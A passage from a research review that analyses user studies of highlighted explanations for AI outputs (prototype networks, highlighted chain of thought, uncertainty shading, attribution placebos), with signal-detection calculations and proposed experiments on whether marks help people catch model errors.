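| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, matched parts | 73% | 54% | 0.53 |
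| ProtoTree, matched parts | 66% | 63% | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM, heatmap only | 72% | 67% | 0.15 |

People believed most of the predictions, including more than half of the wrong ones. The matched parts from ProtoPNet were more informative than the heatmaps, but those from ProtoTree were almost useless. The ranking of explanations clearly depends on the test, because it changed when people saw four possible predictions with their explanations and had to choose the correct one. For photographs that the model had classified correctly, they chose the right option 71% of the time with Grad-CAM, 55% with ProtoPNet and 34% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing.

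Kim and colleagues also had participants rate how similar the matched parts looked. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's own similarity scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. A network can represent two patches as similar even when a person sees nothing obvious in common between them. Highlighting such a match shows readers where to look but doesn't explain what similarity they are supposed to see.

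*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) disputes how much these ratings show. It argues that people differ too much when they grade a vague quality such as similarity on a fine scale, and that *HIVE* hid the activation values the models use in their decisions. Both could lower the correlation, but they probably don't fully explain why it was low, since people also struggled to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

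People took an average of 13.6 minutes to complete the study with ProtoPNet and 10.4 with ProtoTree, compared with 6.9 with Grad-CAM. Part of the extra time went on rating similarity, but several pairs of marked images also take longer to go through than one heatmap. No group saw the same examples without marks, so none of these results shows what the marks themselves contributed.

### Marked passages in a quiz game

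For text, the closest comparison comes from Quizbowl, a quiz game in which players hear or read a question word by word and can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. The clues get easier as the question goes on. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) had people play with the help of a simple AI that found its answers by searching Wikipedia and old quiz questions. They switched three kinds of help on and off, which gave eight combinations:

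- the AI's ten best guesses, with scores;
- passages from the training documents that supported its top guess;
- highlights on the words that the question and those passages had in common.

Highlights appeared in the question, and also in the passages when the player was shown both. The analysis covers 30 experienced players, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 crowdsourcing workers new to the game, who answered 600.

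To find out whether highlights and passages were more useful together, Feng and Boyd-Graber estimated how much each combination improved a player's chance of answering correctly, after allowing for the player's skill and the question's difficulty. They then calculated:

extra gain = effect of both together − effect of highlights alone − effect of passages alone

Experts gained more from highlights and passages together than the sum of what they gained from each alone, but novices did not. For example, if highlights alone added 3 points, passages alone 2 and both together 6, the extra gain would be 1 point. Of the single kinds of help, highlights were the most useful to experts and passages were the most useful to novices.

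Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts can take in more information in the time available and know when they can safely look away from the question. This seems plausible for a timed game, but it may not apply to people reading without a time limit. The estimate for novices is also less precise, since they answered only about 75 questions in each combination.

In one successful case, the highlights matched "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" in a question about Thoreau's essay "Civil Disobedience" to the same words in a passage about Thoreau. Three experts who saw the passage answered correctly before the question was half over. Among experts who did not see it, the earliest correct answer came 72% of the way through.

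In another case, the AI correctly guessed Copernicus, but three experts rejected the guess. The question asked who had written a book with a preface titled "Ad Lectorem", and the passage said that preface was "not actually by him". The highlights marked "Ad Lectorem", "preface" and "book", which appeared in both texts, but didn't help the reader interpret the "not". Highlights based on shared words can show that two texts are about the same thing, but not whether one supports the answer.

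The game also measures speed, because players choose when to interrupt. Highlights did more than guesses or passages to make both groups answer earlier. With the AI's help, novices interrupted at about the same point as experts but were less accurate, which suggests that they trusted the AI too much. However, these figures don't separate highlights in the passages from highlights in the question.

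### Unmarked examples and marked cases

Highlights on the new case may even remove an advantage of examples. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared feature attributions with unmarked examples by having 26 people, mostly with experience in machine learning, think aloud as they made decisions with an AI. Half judged which of five professions a person had from a short biography, and the rest judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from census data.

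Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an explanation and the AI's answer, which was right for ten of the cases. For half the cases, the explanation was a feature attribution calculated with LIME, shown as highlighted words in the biographies and as a bar chart for the census data. For the other half, it was the two most similar training cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

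With highlights, people did no better than they had alone, and they accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. With examples, they accepted fewer wrong answers and did better than either people or the AI did alone. The think-aloud recordings suggest this was partly because the highlights were on the text people were supposed to judge, so some read the highlighted words instead of the whole biography. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less", and another scanned the pink and blue words instead of reading on. The examples were beside the biography, so people could form their own opinion first and ignore the examples if they felt confident.

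No one saw examples with highlights, so this result doesn't show that examples are better without them. The examples also contained information that the highlights lacked. Participants could see when the AI had misclassified a similar person, which could make them suspicious of the current prediction. Chen and colleagues had only 26 participants, and each saw three wrong answers with each kind of explanation, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

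The comments suggest an option that the photograph studies didn't test, which is to highlight parts of the examples but not the new case. Readers would still have to look at the case themselves, but would know which part of the example to compare it with. The drawback is that they wouldn't know which part of the case the AI had matched, although with text this will often be obvious once they have seen the highlighted phrase.

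### Passages that show what a unit of a language model responds to

Researchers who study the inside of language models also use highlighted examples to work out what a single unit of the model, such as a neuron or a combination of neurons, responds to. They collect passages in which the unit was highly active and shade each token according to how active the unit was there. If the passages include "the hearing on 5 May", "born in May" and "closed until May", with "May" shaded each time, a reader would probably conclude that the unit responds to the name of the month. Without the shading, the reader could just as well conclude that it responds to dates in general, or to prepositions.

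These shades show the unit's measured activity, so they avoid the disagreements between attribution methods. They can still mislead, because they show where the unit was active, not which words made it active. For example, a unit might respond to "May" only when other words in the sentence make clear that it is a month and not a surname, but those other words would have no colour.

There appears to be no published experiment in which people interpreted the same passages with and without shading. Shading probably helps a good deal, since a reader of unmarked passages has dozens of tokens to choose from, but nobody seems to have measured how much it helps or how often it leads people to a description that is too narrow. In a simple test, two groups would study the same passages, one with shading and one without, and then predict where the unit would be active in new, unmarked passages.

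### An experiment that could settle the question

For explanations of a model's output, the experiment would need to hold the examples constant and change only the marks. It would have five groups:

| Group | Marks on the new case | Marks on the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | None | Matching part |
| 3 | Matching part | None |
| 4 | Matching part | Matching part |
| 5 | Plausible part chosen at random | Plausible part chosen at random |

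The fifth group sees placebo explanations. Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of highlighting only the example, and comparing groups 3 and 4 would show the effect of highlighting the example when the new case is already highlighted.

Participants would judge whether the model's output was right, and the researchers would record the time spent on right and wrong outputs separately. Half the participants in each group would see a model that was wrong 15% of the time and half a model that was wrong 50% of the time, because boxes that help at one error rate could do harm at the other. The cases should include familiar and unfamiliar categories, and each participant should see a different selection from several hundred cases, so that the result doesn't depend on a handful of items like the pot pie. To detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors that people catch, each group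 would need at least 385 judgments of wrong outputs, and more in practice because judgments by the same person resemble each other.

If marks help people find the evidence, d′ should be higher in group 2 than in group 1, and people should confirm correct outputs faster. If marks persuade people, group 5 should accept more outputs than group 1, both correct and incorrect. If marks only make people more suspicious, as they seem to have done with the birds, group 4 should reject more outputs of both kinds, with no change in d′.

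## Whether faster checking costs error detection

Nguyen and colleagues tested highlighted chain of thought, the method from *HoT* in which a language model tags the facts it uses. With highlights, readers checked answers faster and accepted more of the right ones, but they also accepted many more of the wrong ones. The view that highlights lead readers to the evidence predicts faster and more accurate checking, so it doesn't explain why readers missed more errors.

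### How the model marks its facts

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. In the highlighted version, the model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes its reasoning and puts a fact's number on each phrase that refers to that fact. A short program turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can trace a figure in the answer back to the question.

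Models need examples to do this tagging well. The researchers tagged 15 questions and answers by hand, and GPT-4o followed that pattern to tag eight more for each kind of task. The prompt for a new question contains those eight examples and a request to tag the question and answer in the same way.

Asking for tags also changes a model's answers. Across five models from 2024, the method raised accuracy by two to three percentage points on most kinds of task. Comparing highlighted responses with ordinary ones would therefore have mixed the effect of the colours with the effect of better reasoning. To avoid this, the researchers copied 120 highlighted responses and removed the tags from the copies. Both groups of readers saw the same reasoning with the same mistakes, but only one group saw colours.

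Half of the responses answered arithmetic word problems and half answered questions about a passage of text, with 30 right and 30 wrong in each half. Sixty-three students each judged ten responses, either all highlighted or all plain. They had at most two minutes per response and could not use scratch paper or look anything up.

| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per response | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |
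| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Highlights cut checking time by about a quarter, but the share of errors that readers missed rose from 27.8% to 45.2%. The times combine right and wrong answers, so we can't tell whether readers slowed down when an answer was wrong, as careful checkers would.

### Errors that the colours did not expose

Nguyen and colleagues describe four wrong answers that readers accepted. In one case, a passage about an American football game mentioned three field goals by the same kicker in the fourth quarter. The model did not highlight the third and answered "two", so a reader who counted only the highlighted phrases would have agreed.

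The other three mistakes had little to do with which facts the model had marked. One problem was to find how long a fog bank would take to cross an 85-mile city if it covered 5 miles every 241 minutes. The model correctly set up the multiplication, 17 times 241, but gave 4,100 instead of 4,097. In another, the model highlighted the right sums of money but did not subtract one of them. In the last, it counted all the regions that an uprising reached, when the question was where it started.

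This kind of highlight lets the reader check that the model copied a fact correctly, but it doesn't help with the multiplication, the missing subtraction or the misread question. A reader who confirms that every coloured number matches may feel that they have finished checking, which would produce the persuasion described earlier even though the matches are correct. Four selected cases can't show how often this happened.

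### When highlights raise overall accuracy

Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, which is far more than most users of a current model would meet on problems like these. Highlights gained 5.66 percentage points on right answers and lost 17.38 on wrong ones. If *s* is the share of answers that are right, the gain and the loss cancel out when

*s* × 5.66 = (1 − *s*) × 17.38

which gives *s* = 17.38 / (17.38 + 5.66), or about 75%. Highlights raise overall accuracy when the model is right more often than that, and lower it otherwise.

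This equation treats a missed error as no worse than rejecting a right answer. Often it is much worse, because someone can check a rejected answer again, while a missed error may end up in a patient's notes. If a missed error is *k* times as bad, the loss in the equation is multiplied by *k*.

| Cost of a missed error, relative to rejecting a right answer | Share of right answers above which highlights help |
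|---|---|
| The same | 75.4% |
| Twice as much | 86.0% |
| Five times | 93.9% |
| Ten times | 96.8% |

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would improve readers' accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 17 benchmarks, because models usually answer the benchmark questions correctly. The estimate also includes the higher accuracy of models that write highlighting tags, so not all of the gain comes from readers judging answers better. The estimated effect is negative on SpartQA, a spatial reasoning test on which the models were right only 47% to 72% of the time.

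Even where the estimate is positive, it needs a comparison with a reader who accepts everything.

| Share of right answers | Plain | Highlighted | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 50% |
| 75% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 75% |
| 80% | 77.5% | 78.6% | 80% |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 90% |

Highlights have a clear advantage over plain text only when the model is accurate enough that accepting every answer unchecked would do better than either. Highlights do best of the three only when the model is right about 75% to 78% of the time. Weighting missed errors more heavily moves this range without widening it much. At ten times the weight, it runs from 96.8% to 97.2%. These figures are not forecasts, because readers would probably accept more answers if they knew that errors were rare. They do show that overall accuracy can rise because readers come closer to accepting every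 answer.

On four arithmetic tasks, tagging raised the five models' average accuracy from 87.5% to 90.2%, which would partly offset the additional errors that readers miss when answers are highlighted. If readers behaved as they did in the experiment, they would still miss 4.4 errors per 100 highlighted answers, compared with 3.5 per 100 plain ones. Tagging would have to remove about 38% of the models' mistakes for readers to miss no more errors than they do with plain answers, and here it removed about 21%.

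### A lower standard or poorer judgment

Sensitivity, the d′ introduced earlier, measures how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Response bias, usually written *c*, measures how willing they are to accept an answer:

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

A reader who is as likely to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one has a *c* of 0. A negative *c* means the reader leans towards accepting answers, and a positive *c* means the reader leans towards rejecting them.

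| | z, right answers accepted | z, wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | −0.59 | 1.39 | −0.11 |
| Highlighted | 1.01 | −0.12 | 1.14 | −0.45 |

Both measures worsened with highlights. If highlights had only made readers more willing to accept answers, readers would have accepted about 87% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They actually accepted 84% and 45%, which is slightly worse on both counts.

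The change in bias is much better established than the change in sensitivity. If the 63 students made 630 independent judgments, split evenly between the groups and between right and wrong answers, the 0.34 difference in bias has a standard error of about 0.11. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, but it could easily produce the 0.25 difference in sensitivity, which has a standard error of about 0.22. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each student made ten judgments and some students are more trusting than others.

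Averaging across readers can also make sensitivity appear to drop when no individual's did. For example, a strict reader who accepts 66% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones and a lenient reader who accepts 97% and 69% could each have a d′ of 1.4. Their average rates, 81% and 43%, give a d′ of only 1.08. In the experiment, accuracy on wrong answers varied more among readers with highlights (a spread of 30 points, compared with 22), so averaging may have lowered their d′ more. Calculating d′ for each reader first would avoid the problem, although ten judgments per reader is very few for that calculation.

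### How firm the numbers are

Chance could explain the gain on right answers but is unlikely to explain the loss on wrong answers. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across students and the groups were equal in size, the 95% range for the gain runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 18, while the range for the loss is about 4 to 30 points.

The break-even point is also imprecise because it depends on both numbers. If the loss on wrong answers stayed the same, a gain of 12 points on right answers would put the break-even point at 59%, and a gain of 2 points would put it at 90%. With no gain, highlights would never raise overall accuracy.

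The two-minute time limit also complicates the comparison. When a student ran out of time, the researchers counted the student as having judged the answer "incorrect", reasoning that someone who couldn't verify it in two minutes had little confidence in it. Slower readers run out of time more often, and the plain group was slower. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of plain judgments and 2% of highlighted ones timed out. Without those cases, plain readers would have accepted 88% of right answers and highlighted readers 86%, so the advantage of highlights would disappear. They would have accepted 31% and 46% of wrong answers, respectively, so most of the harm would remain. The researchers also dropped answers that took less than five seconds, to exclude people who were clicking through. This is sensible, but it also removes some answers from people who had stopped checking.

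The experiment tested only students, on only two kinds of problem. It is still the best-controlled test of highlights on language-model answers, because both groups read the same reasoning.

### Marks on doubtful words

A natural remedy is to highlight the words the model is least sure of, which would direct readers to possible errors instead of support for the answer.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four of them. They could also follow links or search the web. One group saw the model's answers with no sign of uncertainty, and another saw each word shaded red according to how uncertain the model was about it. A third group saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a fourth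 saw a diagram with a score for each argument.

The shading comes from the probability that the model gave to each word as it wrote. When a word consists of several tokens, the program averages the logarithms of their probabilities and converts the result into a doubt score:

doubt = 1 − exp(average log probability)

A word of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has an average log probability of −0.34 and a doubt score of 0.29. Readers could hover over a word to see its score, or set a threshold so that only words with scores above it stayed red.

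The red words made people agree with the model more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% without them. Agreement rose by about six points both when the model was right and when it was wrong.

| | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| Doubtful words in red | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | −0.69 |

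The d′ and c values are again calculated from group averages. Sensitivity hardly changed and people leaned further towards accepting, much as they did with highlighted facts. Neither overall accuracy nor time differed significantly.

Marking words as doubtful should have the opposite effect from marking them as important. Readers look to words marked as important for support and may skip the rest as irrelevant. They question words marked as doubtful, but may skip the rest because the lack of a mark reassures them that the model's confidence was high. If the model is overconfident, as models often are, a wrong answer can have very little red shading and look safer than it would if answers weren't shaded at all. Villavicencio and colleagues offer a similar explanation, describing word-level marks as a source of local reassurance.

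The probability of a word is also a poor measure of whether a claim is true. If a model splits its probability between "about" and "roughly", the word it produces may be marked red although no fact is in doubt, while a false date with a high probability stays white. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that readers need to know this to understand such highlighting. Some participants in the medical study called the marks an "attention guide" and others "visual noise". Some may have taken red for emphasis, since highlighting usually marks important words, but the study did not test what they thought the colour meant.

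People who saw the diagram of arguments agreed with the model no more often than the group without marks, but they opened links on fewer questions (32% versus 56%) and searched the web on fewer (25% versus 34%). They seem to have used the diagram in place of outside checks.

Highlighting uncertain information has worked better when it pointed to a single fact that decided the answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked people to choose between two cars by their ratio of cargo space to length, using a search tool built on GPT-3.5. In the first experiment, people finished sooner with it than with an ordinary search engine and did about as well when its information was reliable, but they often accepted its mistakes. For one car, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task called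 for the figure with them down. In a second experiment, colour-coding information by the model's confidence made people much better at spotting errors and improved their decisions. A reader can easily look up one doubtful cargo figure, but has no obvious place to start checking a medical explanation with a dozen reddish words.

### Fetching the evidence or recommending a verdict

Faster checking does not always mean more missed errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% were wrong on average. The researchers gave each third of the participants a different kind of help:

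- the full article;
- the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, found with BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare shared words more weight;
- a language model's explanation of why the answer was or wasn't correct.

The two middle columns of the next table are estimates calculated from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

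| Help | Time per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 91% | 74% | 1.96 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 84% | 81% | 1.87 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 98% | 40% | 1.83 |

People given the three paragraphs were 28% faster than people given the full article and caught at least as many errors. People given the explanation were faster still but missed more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups, so the explanations would have looked best if only accuracy and time had been reported.

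Sensitivity was almost the same in all three groups, but people accepted answers most readily with the explanation (*c* = −1.16), less readily with the full article (−0.35) and least readily with the paragraphs (−0.07). Irons and colleagues relate this to research on automation, which has found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information for them but become complacent when it also recommends a decision. The explanations recommended a decision because the model was prompted to justify the answer whether or not it was true, though in some cases it instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong.

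People who saw three paragraphs rejected about 16% of the correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs did not confirm them. On answers that summarised or listed several points, they were also somewhat less accurate than people who had the whole article, but the difference was not significant. The wrong answers contained made-up facts, such as saying that a study took place in Alberta when it took place in Scotland. Such errors are easier to catch from a single paragraph than subtle distortions are.

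Highlighted chain of thought falls between these two kinds of help. The colours point readers to facts in the question, as a retrieved paragraph would, but the facts appear inside an argument for the model's answer. To use the facts as evidence, readers have to set that argument aside and work out what the facts imply. This may be why the same reasoning became more persuasive with colours, although no experiment has compared highlighted facts with and without the argument.

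### Faster readers who found more

Two other studies report gains in both speed and accuracy. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had people compare two groups of ten short texts written by GPT-4o-mini and describe any general difference between them. In one task, the doctors were mostly men in one group and mostly women in the other. In the second task, the farmers in the two groups grew different crops. Half the time, participants also saw a token pattern, a short list of words that occurred more often in one group, such as "maize, beans".

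| Task | Mean time without pattern | Mean time with pattern | Median time without pattern | Median time with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 208 s | 171 s | 187 s | 150 s |
| Farmers | 301 s | 207 s | 190 s | 154 s |

Significantly more people found the real difference with the patterns than without them, when the share was under 60% for the doctors and 25% for the farmers. Median time fell by about 36 seconds in each task. This is a better measure of the time saved than the mean, which fell by 94 seconds in the second task largely because of a few very slow participants.

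These patterns were always right, so the study is comparable only to the half of the highlighting experiment in which the model's answer was correct. Even with a correct pattern, 43% of people in the farming task reported differences that did not exist, compared with 54% without one. The pattern helped people notice what it described but did much less to prevent these false reports. The data come from only 47 people, and the word list nearly gave away the answer.

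Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether students could spot wrong reasoning. They gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions to school mathematics problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive formats, which presented the reasoning as text, code or a diagram. All three interactive formats showed each quantity in its own colour throughout and kept a summary of the problem in view. Students who thought a solution was wrong had to say which step contained the error.

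| Format | Correct judgments | Faulty step identified | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students with colours caught more errors, which looks like the opposite of the result for highlighted chain of thought. But nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so someone who rejected all of them would have scored 90%. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how often the formats made people reject correct reasoning. The ability to find the faulty step is better evidence of error detection, because rejecting every solution would not help someone find it.

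The colours also came with other changes. Students could step through the interactive text one stage at a time, which may have made them check each calculation. The multiplication in the fog problem would be harder to overlook in such a display. No two formats differed significantly in speed. The paper also reports the same overall test statistic, 13.12, for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a mistake in at least two of the three places.

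### Comparing readers at the same speed

None of these experiments separates the effect of highlighting from the effect of spending less time. Readers of highlighted reasoning spent 15 seconds less on each response, and readers of plain text might also miss more errors if they had to hurry. A third group could read plain responses under a deadline that brought their average time down to 47 seconds. If they caught fewer errors than the readers with highlights, highlighting would be helping people make better use of limited time, but if they caught more, highlighting itself would be making errors harder to catch.

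To show that faster checking doesn't reduce error detection, a study would have to find that readers with highlights catch as many errors as unhurried readers of plain text, within a margin fixed in advance. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because small studies often find none even when one exists. If unhurried readers catch 72% of errors and the margin is five percentage points, each group needs about 1,260 judgments of wrong answers, or about 315 for a margin of ten points. The student experiment had perhaps 160 per group. The researchers should record timeouts separately, report times for both right and wrong answers, and run the test at a realistic error rate as well as at 50%. They could also score each kind of mark by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of this for written justifications, and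 finds that improving scores on it requires outside information suited to the subject.

Two changes to the highlighting seem worth testing first. A second model could tag the key facts in the question without seeing the answer, and the display could then flag any that the answer never used, such as the third field goal. The display could also show each step only after readers approve the previous one, so that they have to look at the arithmetic between the coloured facts. This second change would use up some of the time saved, but it would be worthwhile if readers still finished sooner than with plain text, caught as many errors, within the margin, and rejected no more correct answers.

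## Whether highlights must be true to the model to help

Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters less when someone only has to check a single answer. It should matter more when someone wants to predict what the model will do next, or to find out whether it relies on a cue it shouldn't use, because a highlight in the wrong place would misinform them about the model. Much research on attribution methods assumes that people will understand a model better when its explanations have a higher faithfulness score.

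### Charts with a known cause

Baer and colleagues tested this assumption with their simulated time-series charts. Each chart showed a line of 200 points that wandered up and down at random. The researchers added either a peak, which made the chart Class A, or a valley, which made it Class B. The added shape was 30 points wide and could be anywhere along the line. The line's random movement also produced bumps of similar size, so people could not easily tell which one had been added. The simulated AI always gave the class that matched the added shape.

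A fully correct highlight covered exactly the stretch of the line with the added shape. It showed people where to look, but they still had to see whether the line rose or dipped there and work out what that meant. To make highlights less correct, the researchers slid the coloured stretch sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the shape's width. They also added noise to every highlight to make it look like the output of a real attribution method.

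Participants made 20 practice predictions of the AI's answer with feedback, then 20 test predictions without feedback. They saw the highlights throughout. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the true cause | People | Mean accuracy in the test | Standard deviation | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
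| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues compared pairs of groups with two tests each. The first test looks for any loss of accuracy in the group with the less correct highlights. The second tries to rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more, which would mean two extra errors in 20 predictions:

t₀ = difference / standard error

t_Δ = (difference + 10) / standard error

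With groups of this size, a t₀ below about −1.66 establishes a loss, and a t_Δ above about 1.66 rules out a loss of ten points. In the comparison of 85% with 100%, the difference was −6.6 points and the standard error was about 4.2. This gave a t₀ of −1.6 and a t_Δ of 0.8, so the comparison neither established a loss nor ruled out a loss of ten points.

| Comparison | Difference in points (95% range) | Loss established? | Loss of 10 points ruled out? |
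|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | No | No |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | Yes | No |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | Yes | No |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 (−14.2 to −1.9) | Yes | No |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 (−7.0 to 3.2) | No | Yes |

The first row matters most to people who develop attribution methods, since two methods could plausibly differ by 15 points in correctness. But its result is inconclusive, because the slightly incorrect highlights may have had no effect on people's scores or may have lowered them by almost 15 points.

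Baer and colleagues interpret the pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make no difference. A threshold is possible, but the data fit a simpler explanation just as well, in which accuracy declines steadily until it gets close to chance. Between 100% and 70%, accuracy fell by about 7 points and then by about 8. At 70%, people were right 54.4% of the time, so their accuracy could hardly fall another ten points unless the highlights made them do worse than guessing. The second test was therefore almost certain to rule out such a loss.

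The averages also hide differences between participants. With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. Someone guessing would do this about once in 170 attempts, so these people had learned something. Many of the others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. So less correct highlights reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

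It isn't clear why so many people failed with perfect highlights. The format seems to have confused some of them. When the researchers asked what the AI used, six people in that group described only the coloured areas and didn't mention the line. Across all four groups, 23 people did this. Others may have looked in the right place but not found the rule in 20 practice trials.

Some people also predicted the AI well without naming its rule, or named the rule without predicting well. With fully correct highlights, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule got at least 16 predictions right. But of the 23 people who predicted that well, only 12 named the rule, while 9 named a wrong one, such as the overall trend, and 2 named none. With 85% overlap, 17 people named the rule, but only 8 of them predicted well. Some of this mismatch may be noise, because it is hard to describe a pattern in an abstract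 chart and the researchers counted a brief mention of "peaks" as correct. People may also have learned to match the shape under the colour to a class without forming an idea of what the AI was doing.

People had little sense of how well they were doing. In the group with 55% overlap, which performed no better than guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct highlights.

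Every group in this experiment saw highlights, so the experiment can't show whether the 70% highlights were merely useless or drew people away from the right part of the chart. To find out, researchers need to compare false or empty explanations with no explanation.

### Random colours on hotel reviews

The hotel-review experiment listed by Bansal and colleagues included such a comparison. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdsourcing workers whether reviews were genuine or written to deceive. The model was a simple linear classifier. There were nine groups of 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

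| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | Not significantly better than nothing |
| The model's ten most important words, all in one colour | Slightly but significantly better than nothing |
| The same words, shaded by importance | Slightly but significantly better than nothing |
| The model's verdict | 61.9% |
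| Verdict and random words shaded | At least 67% |
| Verdict and the two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Verdict and the important words shaded | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

People agreed with the model's verdict 73.4% of the time with random shading and 78.7% with real shading. Both rates were significantly higher than with the verdict alone, where the published accuracy implies that people agreed at most 66% of the time. Random shading therefore raised agreement by at least 7 points, and real shading added another 5.

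Lai and Tan take those extra 5 points as evidence that people gained something from the real weights "beyond 'the placebo effect'". They may be right, but people can agree with a model more often without understanding it better. If the model was right on 87% of the reviews, the accuracy and agreement figures for real shading imply that people accepted about 79% of its correct verdicts and 74% of its wrong ones, a difference that was not significant. With random shading, the difference was significant. These figures give no sign that true highlights helped people notice when the model was wrong. Random shading may simply be less convincing, because it will often fall on words like "the".

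Almost any extra detail seems to have made people more likely to agree with the model. In a further test, people who read that the model was 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing on a two-way question, still agreed with it more often than people who read nothing about its accuracy.

The groups that saw no verdict are a cleaner test of whether highlights carry information, because they had no verdict to defer to. They improved only a little, and even that may have depended on three practice reviews, one of which was deceptive and had "my" marked many times. One participant described looking for the reviews with the most "My's" and "I's". No group saw random shading without the verdict, so it is unclear how much of the small gain came from highlighting the right words.

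### Placebo charts for house prices

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) found that a placebo explanation did better than some real ones. They showed 796 crowdworkers pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate on new listings. The explanations were bar charts of feature importance rather than highlights on the listing, and the placebo charts showed random numbers.

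One model in each pair had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. Half the participants saw models with 19 numerical features (the "dense" version), and the other half saw models with eight more features, such as room type (the "sparse" version).

| Explanation | Right choices, dense | Right choices, sparse | Both |
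|---|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Weights of a lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP values | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Ridge and lasso are simple linear models, so their weights describe exactly how they calculate a price. Explanations based on these weights are therefore completely faithful to the model, but overall they did no better than random bars.

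The placebo result likely comes from a part of the display other than the bars, which showed how far each model had missed the price of one listing. According to Dinu and colleagues, a person who always chose the model with the smaller miss would have been right on 5 of the 10 dense items and 6 of the 10 sparse ones, almost exactly how the placebo groups did. People whose charts contained nothing useful may have relied on this moderately useful number, while people with real charts also had the bars to consider.

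The comparison between real explanations is less informative than it appears in the table. In the dense version, the two ridge models were about equally accurate on the test listings, with scores of 0.448 and 0.440, so there was little difference for people to detect. In the sparse version with SHAP, the scores were 0.648 and 0.286. People did best where the models differed most, and the explanation method may have had little effect. The task is also an odd test of faithful explanations, since knowing what a model weighs most heavily is only indirect evidence of whether it will be accurate.

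### Explanations that contradict the answer

People can sometimes tell from an explanation that something is wrong. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), 136 people identified birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The explanation was either a sentence about the bird's features or the three most similar training photographs, with no highlights. Each person saw 12 birds. The AI was right about six of them, and the explanation was correct for half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones.

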